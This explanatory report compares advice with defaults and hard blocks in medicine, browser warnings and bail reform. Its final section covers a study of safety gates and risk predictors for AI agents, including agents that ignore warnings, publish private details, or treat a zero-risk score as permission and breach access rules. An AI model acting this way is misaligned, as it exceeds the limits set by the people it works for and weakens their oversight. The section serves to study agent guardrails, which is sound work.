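Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied antibiotics for respiratory infections that do not call for them, such as colds. They tested three interventions in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles:

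- **Suggested alternatives:** the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Written justification:** the software asked the clinician to type a reason for prescribing the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's medical record.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the colleagues who had the lowest rates.

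The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months, so some practices are counted in more than one row of the table.

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control practices, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
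| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

If the practices that asked for a written reason had improved only as much as the control practices, their rate of inappropriate prescribing would have ended at about 12 percent. It ended at 5 percent, so the intervention prevented more than half of the inappropriate prescriptions that would otherwise have remained. This is a far larger effect than in the imaging trial.

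The control practices also improved by 11 points. A hospital that introduced the written justification everywhere and compared the rates before and after would have credited it with a fall of 18 points instead of 7. The general decline was even larger in an earlier pilot of the same three interventions. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate of clearly inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, with no significant relationship between the fall and any of the interventions. All the clinicians had completed a training module first, and they knew they were in a study.

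Suggesting an easy alternative may help, but neither trial establishes that it reduces clearly inappropriate prescriptions. In the main trial, the estimated effect of suggested alternatives was almost as large as that of peer comparison, but the interval just includes zero, and trends over the 18 months did not differ significantly. In the pilot, suggested alternatives were associated with fewer antibiotics for some less clear-cut respiratory complaints.

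The trial did not separate the effort of typing a justification from the prospect that a colleague would read it, so how much each mattered is unclear, as it was with Kentucky's spoken reasons. Peer comparison had a clear effect without adding any work when the clinician wrote the prescription, so concern about how one compares with colleagues may be enough to change behavior.

But requiring a reason does not always produce compliance, as the record of ICE's officers showed. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020, even though they gave reasons for doing so. Their most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended." A standard phrase like this is quick to give and would not embarrass anyone, whereas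 it is hard to write a convincing reason for treating a cold with antibiotics. This would explain the difference between the settings, but none of these studies tested it.

The benefits also depended on keeping the interventions in place. The researchers removed them after 18 months, and over the next year inappropriate prescribing rose relative to the control practices, according to Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017).

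Peer comparison resembles the regular report on overrides that a state could send its judges, but the evidence on whether the result holds up elsewhere is mixed. I.M. Matters' *Clinician education, feedback led to fewer inappropriate antibiotics for respiratory tract infections* (2021) reports on a trial that combined training with monthly comparisons in 31 Pennsylvania practices. The share of visits with an antibiotic prescription fell from 35.2 to 23.0 percent, but because the trial tested training and comparisons together, it cannot show how much the comparisons contributed.

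A much larger Swiss trial included 3,426 doctors with medium to high prescribing rates and sent some of them quarterly comparisons. EBSCO's *Audits and Feedback to Improve Antibiotic Stewardship* reports that in the second year, the doctors who received them prescribed 8.2 antibiotics per 100 visits and the others prescribed 8.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial counted all antibiotics, including those that patients needed, so a fall in inappropriate prescriptions would have been harder to see. Less frequent feedback may also have been easier to ignore.

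*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomized trials involving children, found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools. This comparison between types of intervention was not itself randomized, because it was made across trials that also differed in their doctors, patients and countries.

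### Drug alerts and false alarms

Hospitals and clinics use alerts to warn doctors about dangerous drug interactions, doses that are too high and allergies in the patient's record. Doctors override most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found override rates for drug-interaction alerts between 56 and 96 percent. In most studies, reviewers judged from the patient's record whether the override was appropriate. The share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent. The reviewers usually agreed closely with each other, so the range probably reflects differences between the alerts, the doctors and the standards each study applied.

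An override rate alone therefore gives little idea of whether doctors are ignoring good advice. In two studies, reviewers judged very different shares of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had screened their alerts to remove unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40 percent, and reviewers judged 68 percent of a sample of overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs that may be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors accepted 22 percent, and reviewers judged 29 percent of the sampled overrides appropriate.

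The table below combines these figures on the assumption that the sampled overrides were typical. This is doubtful because the first study sampled only the doctors with the highest override rates.

| Out of every 100 alerts | Doctor accepted | Doctor appropriately overrode | Doctor inappropriately overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 40 | 41 | 19 |
| Kidney function | 22 | 23 | 55 |

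If the software had forced doctors to follow every alert, it would have prevented 19 inappropriate overrides per 100 drug-interaction alerts, but it would also have stopped 41 prescriptions that reviewers thought reasonable. For the kidney alerts, it would have prevented 55 inappropriate overrides and stopped 23 reasonable prescriptions. The case for a stricter alert is much stronger for the kidney alerts, although it also depends on how much harm each type of mistake causes.

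In the drug-interaction study, 28.5 percent of inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or very low blood pressure, and 16.5 percent put them at risk of heart damage. Appropriate overrides often concerned a temporary change. In the kidney study, for example, a patient's test result might have dipped briefly below the limit for a drug.

The word "override" can also make doctors seem more dismissive than they are. At the Saudi hospital, a third of the reasons doctors gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27 percent were that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, they followed part of the advice while still prescribing the drug. Alanazi and colleagues' figures are based on what the doctors said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

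### Do people stop noticing?

Alert fatigue is the idea that people pay less attention to each warning as they see more of them, especially if many are wrong. In the drug-interaction study, the override rate was 60 percent after the practices had screened out unimportant alerts, near the bottom of the range in the 2020 review. This fits the idea that fewer false alarms lead to fewer overrides, but the practices may have differed from those in other studies in many other ways.

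In the kidney study, prescribers who received 20 or fewer kidney alerts over three years overrode an average of 70 percent of them, while the 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5 percent. Fatigue could explain this, but frequent overriding can also cause frequent alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert and keeps the patient on the drug may see the same alert at the next refill. Doctors with many kidney patients may also receive more alerts and know better when to disregard them, although the reviewers found that the heaviest overriders' decisions were slightly less appropriate than other doctors'.

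The imaging trial provides better evidence, because the researchers could compare clinicians with and without alerts throughout the year. The reduction in targeted scans was roughly the same in each quarter, whereas the effect of the risk score in the Texas county lasted no more than two months. But the average clinician in the imaging trial ordered a targeted scan only about once every three weeks, so the result does not show that doctors would keep reading alerts that appeared many times a day.

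Doyle and colleagues also compared clinicians by how many targeted scans they had ordered before the trial. The alerts reduced these scans by about 36 percent among clinicians who had ordered the fewest and by 7 percent among those who had ordered the most. We would expect this pattern if frequent alerts caused fatigue, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The clinicians who had ordered the most scans still probably accounted for most of those avoided, because they had ordered so many more to begin with.

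A hospital could settle the question by randomly assigning some doctors to receive only the most reliable alerts and the rest to receive every alert, then comparing how often each group overrides the most reliable ones. None of the studies described here did this.

### A page that stays blocked

The default for browser warnings is the opposite of the one in the imaging trial. When a browser warns about a site, it blocks the page until the user chooses to continue, so someone who closes the window or does nothing stays safe.

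In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings in 2013. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick people into revealing information. Connection warnings, also called SSL warnings, appear when the browser cannot confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site. An attacker may be responsible, but often the owner has misconfigured the site.

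| Type of warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Insecure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies had suggested that people ignored warnings much more often. In one, 80 percent of participants continued past a Firefox connection warning on their bank's website. More than 40 percent of the study's participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. People may be less careful in an experiment, where nothing of theirs is at risk.

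The table also fits the idea that people respond more to warnings that are rarely wrong. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, whereas an earlier study found that 20 percent of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false connection warnings. But the three types of warning differ in other ways, and false alarms alone cannot explain why Chrome users continued past malware warnings so much more often than Firefox users, since both browsers used the same list of dangerous sites. Akhawe and Felt suggest that advertisements are part of the reason. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a listed address, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, while Firefox removed the advertisement without showing one. Chrome users therefore saw more warnings on sites they had reason to trust.

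The browsers' handling of repeat visits also exaggerated the difference in bypass rates for connection warnings. By default, Firefox stopped warning users about a site once they had continued to it, while Chrome warned them every time. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspect site but continues to another nine times. The user's bypass rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome, despite identical behavior. Chrome also prevented users from bypassing warnings for some important sites, such as PayPal, and the figures exclude those warnings. This exclusion could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.

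Untrusted certificates caused more than half of Chrome's connection warnings, and users continued past these warnings most often and fastest. They bypassed 82 percent of them, but only 57 percent of warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue, but it could also reflect experience with particular sites. An untrusted certificate produces a warning on every visit, so regular users expect it, while a warning about an expired certificate appears suddenly on a site that used to work.

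Technical skill did not necessarily make people more cautious. In Firefox, 35 percent of Linux users continued past phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent of Windows users, even though Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Linux users tend to be more technically skilled and may have trusted their own judgment more, as some experienced judges did.

The best evidence on warning design comes from a later experiment in Chrome. In the summer of 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015) randomly assigned users of pre-release versions to different connection warnings. The new text was shorter and avoided technical terms. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind a button labeled "Advanced."

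| Warning | Users who stayed away from the site |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, with an increase of 1.2 points (interval about −0.8 to 3.2, if each warning counts as an independent decision). With the text held constant, the new design reduced the number of times users continued by 39 percent. In a separate survey, the new text raised the share of people who correctly identified the threat from 38 to 49 percent. The question had only two possible answers, so even the higher figure was no better than guessing. Users' behavior therefore became much safer, but their understanding of the danger improved little. The weak effect of rewording matches what Zottola and colleagues found in mock bail cases.

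Novelty probably does not explain the result. After Google introduced the new warning in Chrome, the share of people who stayed away rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent four months later. Most users saw no more than one such warning a month.

Part of the increase may have come from people who never found the link to continue. Felt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that some users may have switched to another browser. They received no complaints from people who could not find the link, but someone who thought the page was unavailable would have had little reason to complain. The researchers also could not tell which warnings were false alarms, and some of the additional people who turned back were avoiding a harmless site.

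Requiring extra steps to bypass a warning had a smaller and less certain effect. Akhawe and Felt compared browsers and concluded that additional clicks did not discourage people much. Felt and colleagues, who also drew on a later experiment, estimated that extra steps increase the share of people who heed a warning by 2 to 15 percent, depending on how complicated the steps are.

Neither browser study tested the effect of the safe default, because every version of the warning blocked the page until the user chose to continue. Opposite defaults may not explain the difference between browser warnings and imaging alerts, because the risks of following the advice also differ. A user who leaves a suspicious site may lose only a minute, while a doctor who cancels a scan may miss a disease. Doyle and colleagues note that a hospital could set the software to order the highest-scoring alternative unless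 the clinician objected, but their trial did not test this.

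## What happens when the default changes or the option is removed

Kentucky made this kind of change for people arrested on minor charges. Between 2013 and 2017, counties adopted a program called Administrative Release, which let eligible people go home on recognizance without the usual phone call to a judge. They had no bail to pay upfront or forfeit later.

*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) describes three requirements. The arrest had to be an ordinary one, not, for example, an arrest on a bench warrant. Every charge had to be on a list of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or driving without a license. The two six-point PSA scores had to add up to less than 8. About 21 percent of cases met all three. Eddie Armstrong's scores of 4 and 3 would have been low enough, but a charge of punching his fiancée would have sent his case to a judge.

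Albright used about 137,000 cases from 99 counties to compare eligible and ineligible people in the same counties, before and after each county joined the program. As in the study of House Bill 463, another change that affected only one group could distort the comparison. But the two groups had followed parallel trends for a year and a half before the program, and Albright found no sign that arrests increased or that officials manipulated who qualified.

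| Eligible people | Before the program | Effect of the program, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 |
| Out of jail within a day | 76.6% | +13.7 |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 |
| New arrest before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |

The automatic program prevented 63 percent of money bail orders in this group. House Bill 463's presumption of release had prevented 43 percent among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk points. It had prevented a far smaller share among people with a criminal record, some of whom the automatic program covered.

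Even 63 percent is probably too low, because Albright had to infer who was eligible from court records that did not show, for example, whether a judge had already set bail on an arrest warrant. In the counties that joined last, when procedures were more settled, release on recognizance rose from 20 to 90 percent of apparently eligible cases.

In Kentucky the judge never received the call, so he or she could not step in and set bail, as an ordinary default would have allowed. The results therefore reflect both a new default and the removal of the judge from the first decision. The program also sped up release and ended unsecured bail, which defendants pay only after a violation.

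To separate these effects, Albright used the fact that some counties had mostly set money bail for minor charges while others had mostly set unsecured bail. Ending unsecured bail had little effect on missed court dates or new arrests. Ending money bail had larger effects. Among the people affected, it caused 47 percent to leave jail within a day, 12 percent to miss court, and 4.6 percent to be arrested again. The estimate for new arrests is less certain because its statistical significance depends on the method.

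For every 100 eligible people, therefore, the program spared about 21 from money bail. It got about 10 of them out of jail sooner, and it led two or three to miss court and about one to be arrested again.

These effects on behavior are larger than the 5 percent that Griffin and colleagues guessed for Dane County. The comparable figure for money bail in Kentucky is about 17 percent, although this includes people who couldn't do either because they were in jail. Still, people in the program spent 26 fewer days in jail in total for each additional missed court date.

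Automatic release also gave up some of the benefit of judges' ability to pick out people who were more likely to attend court. Albright estimates that people newly released on recognizance under the program were about twice as likely to miss court as those judges had already been releasing that way. But the change caused only 6.5 percent of the newly released group to miss court, so the judges' stricter conditions had made no difference to attendance for most of them.

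Albright found no evidence that judges compensated by setting higher bail for ineligible people, as the amounts they had to pay did not change.

### A smaller number already on the form

A preset quantity on a prescription form is a simpler kind of default, because the doctor can type over it. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) tested one at 36 primary care and emergency sites in the Bronx. At half the sites, chosen at random within matched pairs, the default for common opioid painkillers was 10 tablets. The usual forms typically had a default of 30 or left the number blank.

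Over the next 18 months, the share of new prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38 to 54 percent at the sites with the new default. It also rose from 28 to 36 percent at the other sites, so about half of the first increase would probably have happened anyway. After adjusting for differences between the sites, doctors and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default added 7.6 points (interval 6.1 to 9.2), which means it prevented about 14 percent of prescriptions for more than 10 tablets. The average prescription shrank by about two tablets.

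The effect may have been modest partly because many doctors were already ignoring the default and choosing their own number of tablets. Before the trial, half of all prescriptions were for 15 tablets or fewer, even though the default on the forms was often 30.

The effect did not fade, unlike that of the Texas county's risk score. Relative to the control sites, the share of small prescriptions was slightly higher from the seventh month on than in the first six months.

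This trial isolates the effect of changing a default much better than the Kentucky study, because the number on the form was the only planned difference between the groups. It does not show why the number mattered. Some doctors may have left it alone to save effort, and others may have taken 10 as the hospital's advice. To compare a default with advice, the researchers would have needed a third group whose software recommended 10 tablets but left the old number on the form.

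The new default could leave some patients without enough pain relief. Overall, the researchers found no significant increase in repeat prescriptions, emergency visits or hospital stays within 30 days. But the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher for the more tightly regulated opioids, such as oxycodone, than for the other opioids, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if 10 tablets were too few for patients in severe pain.

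A hospital can also leave the quantity blank, so that the doctor has to choose. Bachhuber and colleagues describe two earlier studies of this as having mixed results. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports less prescribing after an emergency department removed its preset quantity. But it compares only the four months before and after the change, and the control sites in the Bronx show how much prescribing can fall without any change to the form.

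### An order that the software refused

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested software that blocked any order that would combine the two drugs.

The researchers called the block a "nearly hard stop." Penn Medicine, which ran the two Philadelphia hospitals in the trial, says clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could either enter on the order that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia or bypass the software by phoning the pharmacist.

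Strom and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice. According to the registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, the usual practice was for a pharmacist to recommend stopping the combination. Unlike any of the bail studies, the trial therefore used random assignment to compare advice with something close to removing the option, in the same hospitals and for the same decision.

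| | Alerts | Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | Clinician reordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's advice | 148 | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Near-complete block | 194 | 57.2% | 42.8% |

The block halved the share of orders that went ahead, even though clinicians could still get past it. This effect is much larger than the imaging alerts' 6 percent.

The 10-minute limit may make the block look better than it was. The measure would count the advice as a failure even if the clinician canceled the drug after a pharmacist called half an hour later. It would also count a delay as a success when the block made a patient wait a day for a drug they needed.

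Penn Medicine's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because of delays of this kind. *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, in International Business Times, reports that two patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave some clinicians without it.

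The four delays amount to about 2 percent of the 194 alerts. If clinicians with the block would otherwise have behaved like those who received only advice, the block stopped about 85 orders. But the main result counts orders rather than cases of bleeding, so it cannot show whether the block did more good than harm. The software allowed for one legitimate reason to order the combination, but patients with any other good reason depended on a clinician making a phone call.

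Besides making it harder to proceed, the trial also changed how clinicians were warned. Clinicians with the block saw an immediate message on the screen, while the others got a phone call from a colleague. A hospital could isolate the effect of the block by showing everyone the same message and randomly leaving out the button to continue.

Advice can harm patients too, if it is wrong and doctors follow it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, mentions an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after its introduction. With a block, even a doctor who recognizes the mistake may be unable to correct it in time.

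That risk is smaller when a delay does less harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes software that blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 laboratory tests unless the doctor telephoned the laboratory. Doctors overrode only 3 percent of these blocks, and the hospital saved about $184,000 over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Some doctors may have gone without a useful test to avoid the call, but waiting for a repeat test is usually less dangerous than waiting for an antibiotic.

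Some hospitals have gone further and removed tests from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review of cost studies, reports that doctors ordered fewer tests in every study of this change that it found.

### New York takes bail away for some charges

From January 1, 2020, New York's judges could no longer set bail or order detention for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. They could still release people on recognizance, order supervision or other conditions that required no payment, or, in limited circumstances, order electronic monitoring (Ropac and Rempel, 2023, *Does New York's Bail Reform Law Impact Recidivism?*).

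The same law restricted bail in cases where it remained legal and made every case eligible for supervised release. The pandemic then halted in-person hearings, and in April 2020 legislators passed amendments that let judges set bail in more cases, according to the Vera Institute of Justice. The starting date is also unclear because, according to City Journal, which is critical of the reform, court officials told judges in November 2019 that they could begin early.

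City Journal reports that the monthly re-arrest rate was around 17 to 18 percent before the reform and rose afterwards. This raw comparison doesn't separate the effects of the law from those of the pandemic and any change in who came before the courts.

Ropac and Rempel compared people released in New York City under the new law with similar people who had faced bail or detention before it. The Data Collaborative for Justice, which published the study, reports that 24 percent of those released under the law had a new felony arrest within two years, compared with 27 percent of the earlier group. In cases where judges could still set bail, mostly violent felonies, reducing its use had no effect on re-arrest.

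This comparison may be biased in favor of the reform. Before 2020, judges could choose whom to release, and they may have set bail for people who seemed risky in ways that court records do not show. After 2020, people with the same charges and records went free whether or not a judge would have considered them risky. The people released after 2020 could therefore have been less risky to begin with.

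The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Examining the System-Wide Effect of Eliminating Bail in New York City* compares all cases involving charges for which bail was eliminated with those involving charges still eligible for bail, before and after the reform. This avoids the problem of selecting similar individuals. Eliminating bail was not associated with any change in overall, felony or violent felony re-arrest rates within two years.

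The two results can both be correct, because the second study includes everyone judges would have released anyway. Suppose 1 in 10 people would have faced bail under the old law. A fall of 3 percentage points in their re-arrest rate would lower the rate for the whole group by only 0.3 points, which could easily go undetected.

For the suburbs and upstate regions, the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) also compared charges for which the law eliminated bail with charges for which it kept bail. Both groups became eligible for supervised release, so if that change affected them equally, the comparison isolates the effect of removing bail. But supervision or the pandemic may have affected more serious cases differently, and the pandemic began before the data ended in June 2020. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Did Not Increase Recidivism, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the law did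 not increase re-offending overall, and that an increase among a small high-risk group did not last.

An earlier study of the same regions had less favorable results than the New York City study, but the same groups did better and worse in both. The Data Collaborative for Justice reports that across the state, the reform tended to reduce re-offending among people with less serious charges and little or no recent criminal history, and to increase it among people with more serious charges and a recent history. Judges could no longer set bail for either group, because the law removed bail mainly according to the charge. Kentucky's program excluded many people in the second group by also requiring a low risk score.

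The 2020 amendments restored bail for a group whose re-arrest rates had increased under the original law. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State* therefore studied people released after the amendments took effect in July 2020 and followed them for 50 months. It again found that eliminating bail substantially reduced re-offending in New York City.

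Judges who can no longer set bail may order supervision for people who previously would have had to pay, but also for people who previously would have gone home without conditions. Albright cites an evaluation by Skemer and colleagues (2020) of a New York City supervision program that reduced both money bail and release on recognizance. A fall in bail can therefore overstate how much freer people are before trial. The program gave judges an alternative without taking bail away, so the evaluation does not show how often the 2020 law had the same result.

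### New Jersey gives judges another way to detain people

In January 2017, New Jersey replaced a system that relied heavily on money bail with one based on the PSA's risk estimates, according to MDRC. Of 44,383 defendants eligible for release without bail in 2018, courts ordered only 102 to post bail, and 90 of those had first violated their release conditions, according to Law360.

Judges could still order money bail, so these figures do not show the effect of a complete ban. The reform also let judges respond to risk by ordering monitoring or detaining someone without bail until the case ended. Dane County's commissioner had neither alternative to cash bail.

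The number of people who spent 10 or more days in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*. Some of that drop may have had nothing to do with bail. New Jersey 101.5 reports that MDRC also found that arrests fell 12.5 percent, mostly for the least serious charges, and that police issued many more summonses. The state also set time limits for processing cases. In The Press of Atlantic City's *Bail Reform Has Led to Fewer Arrests, People in Jail Pretrial*, Cindy Redcross, who directs the MDRC center that evaluated the reform, described it as a package that included the "virtual elimination of money bail." It is therefore impossible to tell from MDRC's results how much each part contributed.

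The crime figures that the state judiciary promoted do not show whether the reform raised or lowered crime either, because they include no estimate of what the same people would have done under the old system. Law360 reports that 9.7 percent of released defendants with the lowest risk rating faced new charges before trial, compared with 61.6 percent of those with the highest. This suggests that the score distinguished between people with different levels of risk.

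Defendants with higher scores typically faced more frequent check-ins, electronic monitoring or detention. Whether these substitutes for bail leave defendants worse off depends on whom judges apply them to. Someone who could have paid $500 bail and gone home may be worse off if jailed without bail, but a weekly check-in may be much better for someone who could not have paid.

Illinois went further in 2023, becoming the first state to abolish money bail. According to Albright, supporters of the change wanted firm rules because earlier reforms had left too much to judges' discretion. But judges can still detain people before trial. Albright cites Sims (2025), who found that daily jail populations fell by 16 to 18 percent, less than expected. Because money bail fell to zero, counting only bail orders would greatly exaggerate the effect on jail populations.

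## AI agents that receive risk predictions about their own actions

At each step of a task, an AI agent's language model reads the task and the results so far and proposes an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, which software then carries out. Developers can add a second model that predicts what each proposed action would lead to and scores its risk before the software acts. The software can show this prediction to the agent as advice, or use it in a gate, which holds the action back if the predicted risk is too high.

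Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared offering an agent risk predictions as advice with using them to gate its actions. In their example, an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's private details. If the prediction is only advice, the agent can ask for it, read a warning to remove the details, and publish the report anyway. A gate withholds the report and returns the warning, and the agent must then propose something else, which the gate also checks.

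Four language models each served as an agent on two sets of simulated tasks. HarnessAudit consists of office work, such as filing a compliance report, with limits on which tools and records the agent may use and what it may disclose. IS-Bench consists of household jobs, such as cleaning an electric fan. The agents worked without predictions, with advice, or with a gate. In the main comparison, the same language model served as both agent and predictor.

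When advice was available, the agent received a prediction only if it requested one, whereas the commissioner in Dane County received the printout whether or not they wanted it. The agent experiment therefore measures the effect of making advice available, which could be smaller than the effect of presenting it every time.

### Advice and a gate on the same tasks

The safety score for office work runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks a limit on tools, records or disclosure. The completion score uses the same scale and gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The table shows the change in each score, in points, compared with giving the agent no prediction.

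| Agent | Safety score, no prediction | Safety with advice | Safety with gate | Completion with advice | Completion with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | −3.41 | +8.29 | +0.79 | −1.22 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | +0.61 | +2.69 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | −1.87 | +10.09 | −1.47 | −8.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | +2.61 | +5.78 | −6.50 | −4.66 |

On average, advice lowered the safety score by half a point and the gate raised it by almost 7 points. The gate also lowered the completion score by an average of 3.6 points, although nearly all of that drop came from GLM and Terra.

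Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results. However, they ran Qwen without predictions three times, as the baseline for three different predictors, and its safety scores were 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79. Scores can therefore differ by about 2 points by chance, so the effects of advice on Gemini and GLM are too small to interpret.

Qwen's decline is more convincing because it happened with all three predictors. Its safety score fell by 3.41 points with advice from Qwen itself, 5.90 with advice from Gemini, and 4.78 with advice from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gate raised the score with all three. The option to ask for advice seems to have made this agent, at least, less safe.

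The gate was expensive because it used many more tokens, the small units of text that language models process and developers usually pay for. An office task used an average of about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with the gate. For a household task, the averages were about 45,000, 46,000 and 141,000.

In the household tests, neither arrangement helped consistently. The next table shows how often the agent both completed the task and passed the simulator's safety checks.

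| Agent | No prediction | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% |

Terra never requested advice on a household task, yet its rate was 5.5 points lower when advice was available, so the content of the predictions cannot be the cause. Either chance alone can produce a difference that large, or the presence of the tool distracted the agent.

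Gemini's gain of 12.6 points with the gate is the largest in the table, but the two runs may not be comparable. Zhao and colleagues do not publish the counts behind the percentages. The simplest counts that fit are 32 safe successes in 157 tasks without predictions and 31 in 94 with the gate. If those are right, the gated run left out many tasks, and the gain could depend on which ones.

### What the agents did with the advice

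| Agent, office tasks | Tasks in which it asked for advice | Next action differed from the one it asked about | Unsafe action corrected to a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 95% | 12.50% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 44% | 90% | 20.00% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 90% | 16.67% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 25% | 88% | 0.00% |

The columns have different denominators, so they do not show that the agents changed their minds nine times out of ten and rarely for the better. The first column's denominator is the number of tasks, and the second's is the number of requests for advice, of which one task can contain several. Zhao and colleagues do not state the last column's denominator, which is presumably the number of unsafe actions that the agent asked about.

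That number may be very small. The percentages 12.50, 20.00 and 16.67 match 1 in 8, 1 in 5 and 1 in 6, so each could represent a single corrected action. Many requests may have concerned actions that were already safe, so the low percentages don't show that the advice was useless in the other cases. The same caution applies to GLM on the household tasks, where it changed its action after 100 percent of consultations but asked for advice in only 0.67 percent of tasks, which would be one task in 149.

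The high rate of changed actions may have a cause other than the predicted risk. In one recorded case, the advice included an instruction to produce a safer next action even though the predicted risk was zero. The agent ignored the instruction and repeated its original action, but if every prediction came with that instruction, some agents may have changed harmless actions because of it.

Three of the recorded cases show agents treating a zero-risk prediction as permission. In one, an agent had drafted a compliance report and consulted the predictor before filing it because filing was irreversible. The predictor found no violations, and the agent filed the report, but the test recorded a breach of an access rule. We cannot tell from one case whether the agent would have filed the report anyway, but a mistakenly low score could increase the use of an option that it should discourage.

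The predictors missed risks often enough to matter. Zhao and colleagues also tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that their overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many risky actions they caught. For example, if 5 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that calls every action safe is 95 percent accurate but catches none of the risky ones. Several of the tested predictors also caught a much smaller share of risks when they had to predict risks beyond the next action.

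### Gates that return nonsense

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether agents used the content of the predictions by corrupting it in five ways, always with the gate in place. In four, they removed or damaged the explanation but kept the judgment about whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block the action. In the fifth, they also reversed the judgment. They also tried replacing the prediction with the result of running the proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment.

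| What Qwen received, office tasks | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Gate with the normal explanation | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Gate with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Gate with judgment and advice reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Gate with the result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

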